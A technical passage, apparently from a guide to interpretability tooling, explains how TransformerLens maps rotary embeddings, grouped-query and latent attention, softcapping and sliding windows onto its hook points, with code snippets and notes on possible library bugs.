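Let $P$ be the permutation that swaps coordinates 1 and 2, so that $qP = (q_0, q_2, q_1, q_3)$. When GPT-NeoX's rotation acts on $qP$, it turns the first and third entries by 1 radian per token, and these are $q_0$ and $q_1$. It turns $q_2$ and $q_3$ by 0.01. This is what GPT-J's rotation does to $q$, so the scores agree:

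$$q\,R^{\text{J}}_{i-j}\,k^\top = (qP)\,R^{\text{NeoX}}_{i-j}\,(kP)^\top$$

Since $q = uW_Q + b_Q$, one can apply $P$ to the weights once and for all by reordering the columns of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and the entries of their biases. The following code converts GPT-J's layout to GPT-NeoX's for any width:

```python
r = rotary_dim
order = [*range(0, r, 2), *range(1, r, 2), *range(r, d_head)]   # 0, 2, 1, 3 if r = d_head = 4
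W_Q, b_Q = W_Q[:, :, order], b_Q[:, order]
W_K, b_K = W_K[:, :, order], b_K[:, order]
```

The value and output matrices stay as they are, because RoPE is not applied to the values. If the model has a learned scale for each coordinate of its queries and keys, these scales need the same reordering.

The choice of pairing is arbitrary for a model trained from scratch, but a trained model's weights work only with the pairing used in training. EleutherAI's post has code for both pairings, `rotate_half` from GPT-NeoX and `rotate_every_two` from Mesh Transformer JAX, the codebase behind GPT-J.

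HookedTransformer leaves the columns in their original order and selects the rotation with a config option, `rotary_adjacent_pairs`. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, has a similar option called `interleaved` in its *RotaryEmbedding* operator. Meta's original Llama code rotates adjacent dimensions together, but Hugging Face's conversion script reorders the query and key weights to suit the other pairing. A given column of $W_Q$ can therefore have a different index in Meta's file than in Hugging Face's.

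To see what the wrong pairing does, take a GPT-J head with $q = k = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$:

| Distance in tokens | Score with GPT-J's pairing | Score with GPT-NeoX's pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 1.000 |
| 3 | −0.990 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.862 | 0.540 |

With the wrong pairing, coordinate 1 turns by 0.01 radians per token instead of 1, so the head hardly distinguishes the current token from the one three places back. Some interactions also disappear. A query of $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and a key of $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ should score $\sin(i-j)$, but they score zero at every distance.

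The two pairings always agree at distance zero, so a test with a one-token prompt misses the mistake. A unit test with all-ones vectors also misses it, because both pairings then give $2\cos(i-j) + 2\cos(0.01(i-j))$. The effect is large in a full model, as TransformerBridge's bug with ERNIE 4.5 showed.

### Rules for longer contexts

Developers often train a model on texts of some length $L$ and later extend it to texts $s$ times as long by changing the rotation rates. Most methods of doing this change the rates at every position, so the mapping has to reproduce the change even for short prompts.

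Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, explain why it helps to treat pairs differently. Pair $p$ makes a full turn every $\lambda_p = 2\pi/\theta_p$ tokens, which they call its wavelength. If the wavelength is longer than $L$, the pair never completed a turn in training, so distances beyond $L$ produce angles that the model has never seen. Dividing the rate by $s$ brings these angles back into the familiar range. A pair with a short wavelength has already been through every angle many times. Slowing it down would only make neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. An earlier method, position interpolation, slows all pairs equally, and according to Peng and colleagues, the output of models extended this way began to degrade at around $s = 8$, even after fine-tuning. (Their equation for that method multiplies positions by $s$. This must be a misprint, since their other equations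 treat it as a division.)

Their rule, NTK-by-parts, uses the number of turns a pair makes in the original context, $r_p = L/\lambda_p$:

$$\theta'_p = (1 - \gamma_p)\frac{\theta_p}{s} + \gamma_p\,\theta_p, \qquad \gamma_p = \begin{cases} 0 & r_p < \alpha \\ \dfrac{r_p - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha} & \alpha \le r_p \le \beta \\ 1 & r_p > \beta \end{cases}$$

Peng and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 32$ worked well for the Llama models of the time. Llama 3.1 uses the same rule with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 4$, $L = 8{,}192$ and $s = 8$. Of the 64 pairs in each head, pairs 0 to 28 have wavelengths below 2,048 tokens and keep their original rotation rates. Pairs 35 to 63 have wavelengths above 8,192 tokens and rotate at one-eighth of their original rates. The six pairs in between use a blend of the original and reduced rates.

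In HookedTransformer, `use_NTK_by_parts_rope` turns the rule on, and the constants are `NTK_by_parts_low_freq_factor` ($\alpha$), `NTK_by_parts_high_freq_factor` ($\beta$), `NTK_original_ctx_len` ($L$) and `NTK_by_parts_factor` ($s$). The code's variable `freq` holds $1/\theta_p$, so a pair rotates more slowly when `freq` is larger.

YaRN combines NTK-by-parts with a change to the sharpness of attention. It multiplies every attention score by a constant $1/t$, and Peng and colleagues recommend $\sqrt{1/t} = 0.1\ln s + 1$ for Llama models. For $s = 16$, $\sqrt{1/t}$ is 1.28, so the scores grow by a factor of 1.63. The attention code can stay the same, because multiplying all the sines and cosines by 1.28 scales both the query and the key by 1.28. HookedTransformer applies this multiplier through `yarn_attention_factor`.

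The YaRN code in HookedTransformer follows Hugging Face's implementation, which differs from the formula in the paper. The blend $\gamma_p$ changes linearly with the number of turns $r_p$ in the paper, but with the pair's index $p$ in the code. Because the number of turns falls exponentially as the index rises, the two methods can give very different rotation rates. With Llama 2's sizes ($L$ = 4,096, 64 pairs, base 10,000), $s = 16$ and the recommended $\alpha$ and $\beta$, pair 33 turns at 53% of its original rate in the code and 20% under the formula. A developer who implemented YaRN from the paper would therefore not reproduce Hugging Face's logits.

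The constants also differ between models. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that YaRN has worked well in many models but still needs tuning. It also covers LongRoPE, which learns a scale for each pair of dimensions. As of May 2026, HookedTransformer's code has no option for LongRoPE, so a model that uses it would need new arithmetic in that code.

### Local and global bases in Gemma 3

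HookedTransformer stores Gemma 3's two bases as `rotary_base_local` (10,000) for the local (sliding-window) layers and `rotary_base` (1,000,000) for the global layers. When it builds a layer, it picks the base by the layer's type and computes a table of sines and cosines for positions up to `n_ctx`. For the 4B model, it also divides the rotation speed of every pair in the global layers by 8, so pair 0 turns by 1 radian per token in a local layer and by 0.125 radians in a global one.

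The May 2026 code appears to have a bug when a prompt is longer than the table. The function `_extend_rotary_embeddings` then builds a longer table, but it always uses `rotary_base`, even in a local layer. The new table replaces the old one, so the angles change for early tokens too. In a head with 128 pairs, pair 64 of a local layer would rotate by 0.001 radians per token instead of 0.01. During text generation, this change would happen at the first token past `n_ctx`.

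This conclusion comes from reading the code, not from measuring a failure. Setting `n_ctx` to at least the length of the longest text, including both prompt and generated tokens, avoids the problem because the function then never runs.

The project's tests would probably not have caught it. The May 9, 2026 test run, for which TransformerLens published coverage, never executed the lines that extend the table or those that handle local bases, adjacent pairs, NTK-by-parts or YaRN. Other tests may cover them, but a researcher who relies on one of these options in HookedTransformer should compare its logits with Hugging Face's on a long prompt.

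### Hook points before and after the rotation

HookedTransformer has hook points before the rotation (`hook_q` and `hook_k`) and after it (`hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`). Only the dot products of the rotated vectors give the attention scores.

The choice of hook also matters for interventions. Suppose a researcher copies a key from position 20 of one prompt to position 5 of another. If she reads and writes the key at `hook_k`, the model rotates it for position 5, and the attention score for a query at position 30 correctly reflects a distance of 25 tokens. If she uses `hook_rot_k` instead, the key keeps its rotation for position 20, and the score reflects a distance of 10 tokens.

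When the model reuses cached keys during generation, the two hook points also differ in shape. HookedTransformer caches keys before rotating them and rotates the whole cache again at each step, so `hook_k` receives only the new tokens' keys, while `hook_rot_k` receives all of them. Caching rotated keys would be more efficient, but Peng and colleagues point out that caching before rotation is correct for methods that change $s$ as the text grows, because each change alters every key's angle.

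### What happens to the QK matrix

In GPT-2, the product $W_QW_K^\top$ determines a head's scores, apart from the biases and the constant $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. In a rotary model, the rotation comes between the two matrices:

$$u_i\,W_Q\,R_{i-j}\,W_K^\top\,u_j^\top$$

There is now a different QK matrix for each distance $D = i - j$. For pair $p$, let $a_p$ and $b_p$ be its two columns in $W_Q$, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ the matching columns in $W_K$. Multiplying out gives

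$$W_QR_DW_K^\top = \sum_p \Big[\cos(D\theta_p)\,(a_pc_p^\top + b_pd_p^\top) + \sin(D\theta_p)\,(a_pd_p^\top - b_pc_p^\top)\Big] + C$$

where $C$ is the contribution of the coordinates that don't rotate, 48 of the 64 in Pythia-160m. The library's `attn.QK` property still returns the plain product $W_QW_K^\top$, which is this matrix at $D = 0$. It describes how a token attends to itself. The sine terms are missing from it entirely, so one can't recover the scores at other distances from the product alone.

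The plain product is still a fair approximation for slow pairs at short range, where the cosine stays near 1 and the sine near 0. The fast pairs are another matter, and *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar observation, that coordinates respond to distance on several different scales. To get the matrix for a chosen distance, one can pass the weights through the layer's own rotation:

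```python
attn = model.blocks[5].attn                      # Pythia-160m as a HookedTransformer

def rotate(W, position):                         # W: [head, d_model, d_head]
    W = einops.rearrange(W, "head m d -> m 1 head d")
    return attn.apply_rotary(W, position)[:, 0]  # [d_model, head, d_head]

QK_10 = rotate(attn.W_Q, 10)[:, 3] @ rotate(attn.W_K, 0)[:, 3].T   # head 3, D = 10
```

Rotation also makes single columns of $W_Q$ more meaningful. In GPT-2, one can mix a head's query coordinates with any invertible matrix and cancel the effect with a matching change to the keys. In a rotary model, this works only if the matrix commutes with the rotation, which means that within the rotated part it can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. Each pair therefore has a fixed wavelength, and one can study how a head uses the pairs that rotate quickly and those that rotate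 slowly.

Rotary embeddings also change the effect of the key bias. In GPT-2, $b_K$ adds the same amount to a query's score with every token. The softmax cancels this amount, so a loader could drop the key bias without changing any prediction. In a rotary model with biases, such as Pythia, the rotation makes the amount depend on distance. The term $b_QR_Db_K^\top$ depends only on distance, so a head could use it to favour the previous token, for example, whatever the text is.

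### Sines and cosines in TransformerBridge

TransformerBridge avoids most of the settings above. According to TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.rotary_embedding` module, the bridge wraps Hugging Face's rotary module and uses the cosines and sines it returns. The base, any context-extension rule and Gemma 3's two sets of angles therefore come from the original code, and a new rule such as LongRoPE needs no new formula in the bridge.

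The cosines and sines pass through two hook points, `hook_cos` and `hook_sin`. Replacing the cosines with ones and the sines with zeros removes the rotary position information from every layer that receives them. HookedTransformer's attention code has no such hook points and keeps its tables in ordinary buffers, although the documentation says the hook points match HookedTransformer.

The bridge must still apply the angles to the right coordinates wherever it recomputes attention. CodeGen, Salesforce's family of code models, is an example. Its attention layers keep sines and cosines in a buffer instead of a separate module. The bridge reads this buffer, turns adjacent pairs within the first `rotary_dim` coordinates and leaves the rest alone, as TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/codegen_attention.py* (2026) shows. The pairing is in the bridge's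 own code here, so a mistake in it would be as harmful as in HookedTransformer. (For tests that run one attention layer alone, an adapter may also have to supply the rotary module through a `setup_component_testing` override.)

CodeGen's bridge has no hook points on the rotated queries and keys. `attn.q.hook_out` and `attn.k.hook_out` come before the rotation, and the next hook point is on the attention scores. The bridge also caches CodeGen's keys after rotating them, whereas HookedTransformer caches keys before rotating them, so code that reads keys from the cache gets different vectors from the two classes.

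## Mapping grouped-query attention

GPT-2 uses multi-head attention, in which every query head has its own key head and value head. In GPTBigCode's multi-query attention, all the query heads share one key head and one value head. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention (GQA), an intermediate design that divides the query heads into groups of equal size and gives each group one key head and one value head.

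With $H$ query heads and $G$ key-value heads, query head $h$ uses key-value head $g(h) = \lfloor hG/H \rfloor$, counting from zero. Leaving out the causal mask and any rotation,

$$S^h_{ij} = \frac{q^h_i \cdot k^{g(h)}_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad z^h = A^h v^{g(h)}$$

$G = H$ gives multi-head attention and $G = 1$ gives multi-query attention. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so query heads 0 to 3 use key head 0, query heads 4 to 7 use key head 1, and so on. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and its own output matrix.

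### Why models share key and value heads

A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and it has to load the whole cache from memory for every new token. With long texts, this loading can take more time than the arithmetic. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and heads of width 128, so in half precision its cache for 8,192 tokens takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 8192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.07 \text{ GB}$$

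where the first 2 counts keys and values. With 32 key-value heads it would take 4.3 GB.

Ainslie and colleagues measured the effect on T5 XXL, a Google model with multi-head attention. They averaged the key and value heads within each group, then trained the converted model for another 5% of its original pre-training steps. The scores below are averages over seven datasets for summarization, translation and question answering.

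| Version of T5 XXL | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |

GQA kept almost all of the quality of multi-head attention at nearly the speed of multi-query attention. Multi-query attention was also harder to train. Smaller T5 models trained with it from scratch had frequent loss spikes and diverged during fine-tuning on long inputs. The paper includes no large GQA model trained from scratch for comparison, so its results don't show how GQA affects the quality of a model like Llama 3, which had it from the start.

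### One key matrix per query head

Code written for GPT-2 assumes that each query head has a key matrix with the same index:

```python
for h in range(n_heads):
    QK = W_Q[h] @ W_K[h].T
```

Llama 3 8B's checkpoint has only eight key matrices per layer, so the loop would compute the right product for head 0 and the wrong one for heads 1 to 7, then stop with an index error at head 8. A researcher who looked only at query head 3 would see no error, although the loop would have used key head 3, which belongs to query heads 12 to 15.

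HookedTransformer stores the weights in grouped form and expands them when someone reads them. For Llama 3 8B, its loader does roughly the following:

```python
W_K = hf_model.model.layers[0].self_attn.k_proj.weight     # [1024, 4096]
state_dict["blocks.0.attn._W_K"] = einops.rearrange(
    W_K, "(n h) m -> n m h", n=8                            # [8, 4096, 128]
)
```

The underscore marks the stored weights. `W_K`, without the underscore, is a property that repeats each stored matrix four times whenever code reads it, as TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows:

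```python
W_K = torch.repeat_interleave(attn._W_K, repeats=4, dim=0)  # [32, 4096, 128]
```

The stored key weights of one layer have 8 × 4096 × 128 = 4,194,304 entries, and the expanded ones have 16,777,216. The value weights are expanded the same way, as are the biases in models that have them. `attn.QK[5]` therefore returns the correct product for query head 5, though, as the previous section explains, this product describes the scores only at distance zero.

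The order of the copies matters. `repeat_interleave` puts the four copies of each matrix next to each other, so the key heads run 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. PyTorch's `repeat` would run through heads 0 to 7 and start again, which gives a tensor of the same shape with the wrong key matrix for 28 of the 32 query heads. (Heads 0, 10, 21 and 31 would come out right by coincidence.)

The forward pass does not normally use the expanded weights. It goes through these steps:

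1. It multiplies the input by the stored `_W_K` and `_W_V`, which gives keys and values of shape [batch, pos, 8, 128]. The queries have shape [batch, pos, 32, 128].
2. It passes the three tensors through `hook_q`, `hook_k` and `hook_v`.
3. It rotates the queries and keys.
4. It repeats each key four times and computes the attention scores, which have shape [batch, 32, query_pos, key_pos].
5. It repeats each value four times and computes the weighted values $z$, of shape [batch, pos, 32, 128].

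The keys and values therefore stay small until just before they are used. PyTorch's attention function also accepts grouped tensors, according to the post *Added Grouped Query Attention to scaled_dot_product_attention API*. Its plain kernel expands them with `repeat_interleave`, while its faster flash-attention kernel needs no expansion. In one of the post's benchmarks, with 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads and 2,048 tokens, this support cut forward-call time from 119.7 to 100.7 milliseconds.

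(The notes in TransformerLens' parent class for attention describe GQA as having fewer query and key heads than value heads. That is a slip, since the query heads are the more numerous ones.)

### Experiments on shared heads

The weights look like GPT-2's after expansion, but the activations at `hook_k` and `hook_v` do not. Suppose a researcher has cached the keys of another prompt in `other_k` and wants to copy one of them into the current run:

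```python
K = "blocks.5.attn.hook_k"
S = "blocks.5.attn.hook_attn_scores"

def patch_key(k, hook):                  # k: [batch, pos, 8, 128]
    k = k.clone()
    k[:, 4, 1] = other_k[:, 4, 1]        # token 4, key head 1
    return k

logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(K, patch_key)])
```

The patch changes how strongly query heads 4 to 7 attend to token 4, so if the logits change, any of the four could be responsible. If the researcher had written `k[:, 4, 5]` to reach query head 5, as in GPT-2, the patch would have changed query heads 20 to 23 instead, again without an error.

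The gradient at key head 1 is likewise the sum of the gradients from query heads 4 to 7, so a method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of patches gives one number for the whole group. If two query heads in a group have opposite effects, this number can be close to zero even though both heads matter.

#### Ungrouping the heads

In HookedTransformer, calling `model.set_ungroup_grouped_query_attention(True)` gives every query head its own copy of the keys and values. This option is off by default. When it is on, the forward pass multiplies the input by the expanded `W_K` and `W_V` instead of expanding the keys and values later, so `hook_k` and `hook_v` receive tensors of shape [batch, pos, 32, 128]. Without interventions, the logits are the same apart from rounding.

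With this option, the key and value projections require four times the arithmetic and produce four times as many activations. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens in half precision, caching the keys and values of all 32 layers takes 4.3 GB instead of 1.07 GB. The model also has to build the expanded weight matrices, which take up 34 MB each in half precision.

With ungrouped heads, a researcher can change the key that query head 5 receives without changing the keys of heads 4, 6 and 7. The original model has no activation that corresponds to this edit, and no change to its key weights could produce it. An edit has an equivalent at the original keys only if it changes all four copies of the key in the same way. I don't think this makes the single-head edit illegitimate.

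It tests one path, from key head 1 to query head 5, which is often what a researcher tracing a circuit wants.

One can also test this path without ungrouping, by running the model twice. The first run applies the patch and saves the scores of head 5. The second run leaves the keys alone and replaces only those scores:

```python
saved = {}

def save_scores(scores, hook):           # scores: [batch, 32, query_pos, key_pos]
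    saved["head 5"] = scores[:, 5].clone()

def replace_scores(scores, hook):
    scores = scores.clone()
    scores[:, 5] = saved["head 5"]
    return scores

model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(K, patch_key), (S, save_scores)])
logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(S, replace_scores)])
```

For a value, the same method works with the weighted values at `hook_z`.

#### Editing and comparing weights

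Because `W_K` is a fresh copy each time, editing it in place has no effect on the model:

```python
attn = model.blocks[5].attn
attn.W_K[5] = 0                          # changes a temporary copy

with torch.no_grad():
    attn._W_K[1] = 0                     # changes the model, for query heads 4 to 7
```

The first edit raises no error, so in an experiment that relied on it, removing head 5's key matrix would appear to make no difference. Assigning a complete new tensor to `W_K` doesn't help either, because the property's setter passes the tensor to `_W_K` without regrouping it. A tensor with 32 heads would have the wrong shape for storage.

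Sharing also makes the heads in a group similar by construction. The OV matrices of heads 4 to 7 are $W_V^1W_O^4$ to $W_V^1W_O^7$. They have the same first factor, so all four heads read the same directions of the residual stream (at most 128) and differ only in what they write. A researcher who finds that two heads read similar information should first check whether they are in the same group.

### Key and value shapes in TransformerBridge

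TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about what the bridge returns for these models. According to the migration guide, the attention weights keep the shape [n_heads, d_model, d_head], which would mean 32 key matrices for Llama 3 8B. But the *Architecture Adapter Specification* describes a conversion that splits the key and value weights by the number of key-value heads. The reference for the attention component matches the specification and notes that `W_K` and `W_V` use this smaller number under GQA.

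In the source code of TransformerLens's bridge, the model-wide `W_K` stacks the layers' key weights without expanding them. The bridge therefore returns 8 key matrices per layer, while HookedTransformer returns 32.

The TransformerLens hook documentation has a similar problem. It gives the shape of the key projection's output as (batch, pos, d_model) in one place and (batch, pos, n_heads, d_head) in another. Neither can be right for Llama 3 8B, whose key projection produces 1,024 numbers per token, enough for 8 heads of width 128.

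| Llama 3 8B | HookedTransformer | HookedTransformer, ungrouped | TransformerBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `W_K` and `W_V` of one layer | [32, 4096, 128] | [32, 4096, 128] | [8, 4096, 128] |
| Keys and values at their hook points | [batch, pos, 8, 128] | [batch, pos, 32, 128] | [batch, pos, 8, 128] |
| Queries and weighted values | [batch, pos, 32, 128] | [batch, pos, 32, 128] | [batch, pos, 32, 128] |

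The difference in the first row can break code moved from HookedTransformer to the bridge, and it also appears to break some of the bridge's own functions. `bridge.QK` combines `W_Q` with `W_K` directly, but PyTorch can't match 32 query heads with 8 key heads, so the call should raise an error for Llama 3 8B. `bridge.OV` and `all_composition_scores` have the same problem. Multi-query models should avoid it, because PyTorch automatically stretches an axis of length one. These conclusions come from reading the code, not running it.

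The following lines give one key matrix per query head in either class:

```python
attn = model.blocks[5].attn
repeats = model.cfg.n_heads // attn.W_K.shape[0]      # 4 on the bridge, 1 on HookedTransformer
W_K = attn.W_K.repeat_interleave(repeats, dim=0)      # [32, 4096, 128]
```

The bridge's source code has no equivalent of the ungroup option. To change the keys of a single query head, a researcher can use the two-run method above, with `blocks.5.attn.k.hook_out` as the key hook point. nnterp has no standard names for keys, so the researcher has to work with the output of `k_proj`, where key head 1 occupies columns 128 to 255.

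### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek shrinks the cache in another way, with multi-head latent attention (MLA). The model compresses each token into a short latent vector and computes every head's key and value from it, rather than sharing keys and values between heads. In the 128-head model that McCormick (2025) describes, the model projects each token from 7,168 numbers down to 512, so each head's key and value matrices are 512 × 128 instead of 7,168 × 128.

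Writing $c_j$ for the latent vector of token $j$,

$$c_j = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(u_jW_{down}), \qquad k^h_j = c_jW_{UK}^h, \qquad v^h_j = c_jW_{UV}^h$$

This leaves out position. In DeepSeek-V3, a separate projection of the token produces 64 more key coordinates, which the model rotates according to the token's position and shares among all heads. A complete key has 128 + 64 = 192 coordinates, and the cache stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer, compared with 2,048 for Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model.

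GQA is close to a special case of MLA. If the latent vector held Llama's eight keys and eight values side by side, the matrices $W_{UK}^h$ and $W_{UV}^h$ would only have to copy out the key and value that head $h$ uses. MLA can learn other matrices, and *TransMLA* argues that this makes it more expressive than GQA for a cache of the same size.

#### What happens to the keys

MLA strains the standard form because a program can run the model without ever computing a head's key. Leaving out the rotated coordinates again, the score is

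$$q^h_i \cdot k^h_j = q^h_i\,(c_jW_{UK}^h)^\top = (q^h_iW_{UK}^{h\top})\,c_j^\top$$

so the program can transform the query and compare it with the latent vector directly. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *TransMLA*, call this the Absorb operation and explain that it stops the cache from growing back to its original size. In a program that works this way, `hook_k` would have nothing to attach to.

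There is no exact counterpart to $W_K^h$ either. Multiplying $W_{down}$ by the normalization's learned scale and then by $W_{UK}^h$ gives a 7,168 × 128 matrix. But the normalization also divides each latent vector by its own root mean square, so this matrix gives a head's unrotated key coordinates only up to a factor that varies by token. The matrix is still useful for analysis. These coordinates do not rotate, so the QK product built from them is the same at every distance, unlike Llama's.

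#### Hook points for latent attention

TransformerBridge has a separate attention component for these models. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention module*, this component recomputes the attention layer step by step, following Hugging Face's DeepSeek-V3 code, which produces separate keys and values for each head. TransformerLens uses the component for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share one Hugging Face class.

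| Hook point | Activation in a latent-attention model |
|---|---|
| `hook_q_latent` | Compressed queries |
| `hook_kv_latent` | Compressed keys and values |
| `hook_rot_q`, `hook_rot_k` | Only the rotated coordinates |
| `hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | Complete queries, keys and values, after decompression and rotation |
| `hook_attn_scores`, `hook_pattern` | Scores before and after the softmax |
| `hook_z` | Weighted values |

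The properties `W_Q`, `W_K` and `W_V` do not exist for these models, so researchers have to use the weights of the original projections, such as `q_a_proj` and `q_b_proj`. The bridge also cannot give queries, keys and values separate copies of the residual stream.

The same hook name can refer to different activations in different models. In Llama, `hook_k` gives the keys before rotation, with one key for every four query heads. In DeepSeek-V3, it gives the keys after rotation, with one for each of the 128 heads. This makes it easier to patch a single head in DeepSeek-V3, but a key copied to another position keeps the rotation of its old position. The documentation does not give the tensor shapes at these hook points, so printing them before indexing a head is worthwhile.

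Patching `hook_kv_latent` is a much broader intervention because it changes the keys and values of all 128 heads for that token. It does not change the rotated key coordinates, which do not come from the latent vector.

Recomputing the layer also brings back the risk of rotation errors. The TransformerLens developers fixed one while adding GLM-4.7-Flash, another model with latent attention, according to commit notes in GitCode's mirror of the repository. The component read the config setting for pairing adjacent coordinates but never applied it, and its output differed from the original by about 0.005. More models could need this component in future, because existing models can be converted to latent attention. In *Towards Economical Inference*, Ji, Guo and colleagues convert models such as Llama by fine-tuning them, so even a model from a familiar family may have no `W_K`.

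## Mapping softcapped scores, sliding windows and query-key normalization

Newer models add steps before, between and after GPT-2's scaled dot product and softmax. Most of these steps take a line or two of code, but a mapping must also apply them in the right order.

### From dot product to pattern

HookedTransformer runs every model's attention through one fixed sequence, and config options switch individual steps on or off. The attention code in TransformerLens has this order:

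| Step | Operation | Hook point after it |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Multiply the layer's input by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and add the biases | `hook_q`, `hook_k` |
| Query-key normalization | Rescale queries and keys to a standard size | – |
| Rotation | Apply RoPE | `hook_rot_q`, `hook_rot_k` |
| Scaling | Take the dot product and divide it by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ | – |
| Softcap | Limit the score smoothly to a range | – |
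| Position bias | Add a number that depends on distance | – |
| Mask | Set the scores of hidden tokens to $-\infty$ | `hook_attn_scores` |
| Softmax | Turn each row into weights | `hook_pattern` |

If the dot product of a rotated query and key in a 256-dimensional Gemma 2 head is 160, dividing by $\sqrt{256} = 16$ gives a score of 10. Gemma 2's softcap reduces this to 9.87. The model adds no position bias, and the mask leaves the score unchanged if the key is visible, so the value at `hook_attn_scores` is 9.87.

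If a developer applied the cap before the division, a score of 160 would become 49.8 after the cap and 3.11 after the division. The key would then get only 22.5 times as much attention as a key that scores zero, when it should get about 19,000 times as much.

Applying the softcap after the mask would turn the mask's $-\infty$ into −50, so masked tokens would get a little attention. This is harmless when the visible scores are near zero, because $e^{-50}$ is tiny. But in a head whose visible scores are all around −40, each masked token would get about 1/22,000 of the weight of a visible one.

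The order of normalization and rotation matters because RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Without the scales, the order wouldn't matter, since rotating a vector doesn't change its root mean square. Suppose a pair of coordinates is $(1, 1)$, its scales are $(2, 1)$ and the rotation is a quarter turn. Normalizing first gives $(2, 1)$ and then $(-1, 2)$. Rotating first gives $(-1, 1)$ and then $(-2, 1)$. If a model that normalizes first is mapped to a form that rotates first, its scores would depend on the tokens' absolute positions as well as the distance between them.

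The scaling and bias steps vary too. GPT-Neo skips the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. Stanford's GPT-2 replications, named Mistral but unrelated to the company Mistral AI, divide the scores by both $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ and the layer number, counting from one. Bloom uses ALiBi, a position bias that lowers each score by a multiple of the distance between the query and key positions. In a layer with 8 heads, the multiple would be 1/2 for the first head, 1/4 for the second and so on down to 1/256.

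Since `hook_attn_scores` comes after the cap and the mask, neither applies to a researcher's edits. A score set to 100 stays at 100, even in Gemma 2. If she replaces a $-\infty$ with a finite number, the head can attend to a token that the mask normally blocks, possibly a future one.

### Softcapping

Softcapping replaces a score $s$ with

$$c \tanh(s / c)$$

where $c$ is the cap. Small scores hardly change, and large ones level off just below the cap. With $c = 50$:

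| Score before | Score after | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.87 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 47.3 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 0.07 |

The cap reduces the ratio between the weights of keys with scores of 100 and 90 from $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ to about 2.4. The last column matters for methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of a patch. At a score of 100, the gradient with respect to the query is 7% of what it would be without the cap, so these methods can badly underestimate the effect of a patch that lowers the score a lot.

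Gemma 2 caps attention scores at 50 and final logits at 30, and xAI's Grok-1 caps attention scores at 30. HookedTransformer sets these caps with separate options, `attn_scores_soft_cap` and `output_logits_soft_cap`, and applies each cap only if its value is positive.

The cap on the final logits never changes their order, so a model that lacks it still ranks the next tokens correctly. Its probabilities are wrong, though. Logits of 25 and 20 become 20.5 and 17.5 under a cap of 30, which reduces the odds between the two tokens from 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1. A test that compares only the top prediction would miss a forgotten logit cap. Experiments that split a logit into contributions from individual layers should use the logits before the cap, since only those are sums of contributions. (The cap also rules out one common form of weight processing, centring the unembedding matrix.)

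#### Kernels without a softcap

Hugging Face runs most models on PyTorch's `scaled_dot_product_attention` (SDPA) by default. It can add a mask or bias to the scores, but it has no softcap argument, and a fixed bias can't reproduce the softcap's tanh. A Gemma 2 model that runs on SDPA therefore runs without its attention cap. Recent versions of FlashAttention have a softcap argument, and PyTorch's FlexAttention can apply a softcap through `score_mod`, a user-supplied function that changes each score separately.

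TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes SDPA and eager attention as mathematically equivalent for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, with only small numerical differences. This is true for Gemma 3, which has no attention cap, but for Gemma 2 it is only approximately true when the scores are small. TransformerBridge should not have this problem, because it uses eager attention and applies the cap in its own code. But a researcher who compares it with a Gemma 2 model using SDPA may find differences that aren't due to the bridge.

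### Sliding windows

With a sliding window of $w$ tokens, the query at position $i$ can attend to the key at position $j$ only if

$$i - w < j \le i$$

The window includes the current token. With $w = 3$, the token at position 4 sees positions 2, 3 and 4. The following table shows its row of scores and the resulting weights with and without the window:

| Key position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
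| Score before the mask | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Weight, causal mask only | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Weight, window of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 |

A developer who wrote $i - w \le j$ would also include position 1. One extra token among thousands changes the logits very little, and the mistake has no effect on prompts of at most $w$ tokens. Gemma 2's window is 4,096 tokens, so only a longer prompt can reveal the mistake.

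HookedTransformer builds the mask by taking the ordinary causal mask and removing everything below a diagonal:

```python
causal = torch.tril(torch.ones(n_ctx, n_ctx)).bool()
local = torch.triu(causal, 1 - window_size)
```

When a prompt is longer than `n_ctx`, the code builds a longer mask and correctly keeps the sliding window in local layers, unlike the code that extends the rotary tables.

#### A list of layer types

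Few recent models use a window in every layer. HookedTransformer's config has one window size and a list, `attn_types`, with "local" or "global" for each layer. The list is enough to describe quite different models:

| Model | Window | Layer types |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 4,096 | All local |
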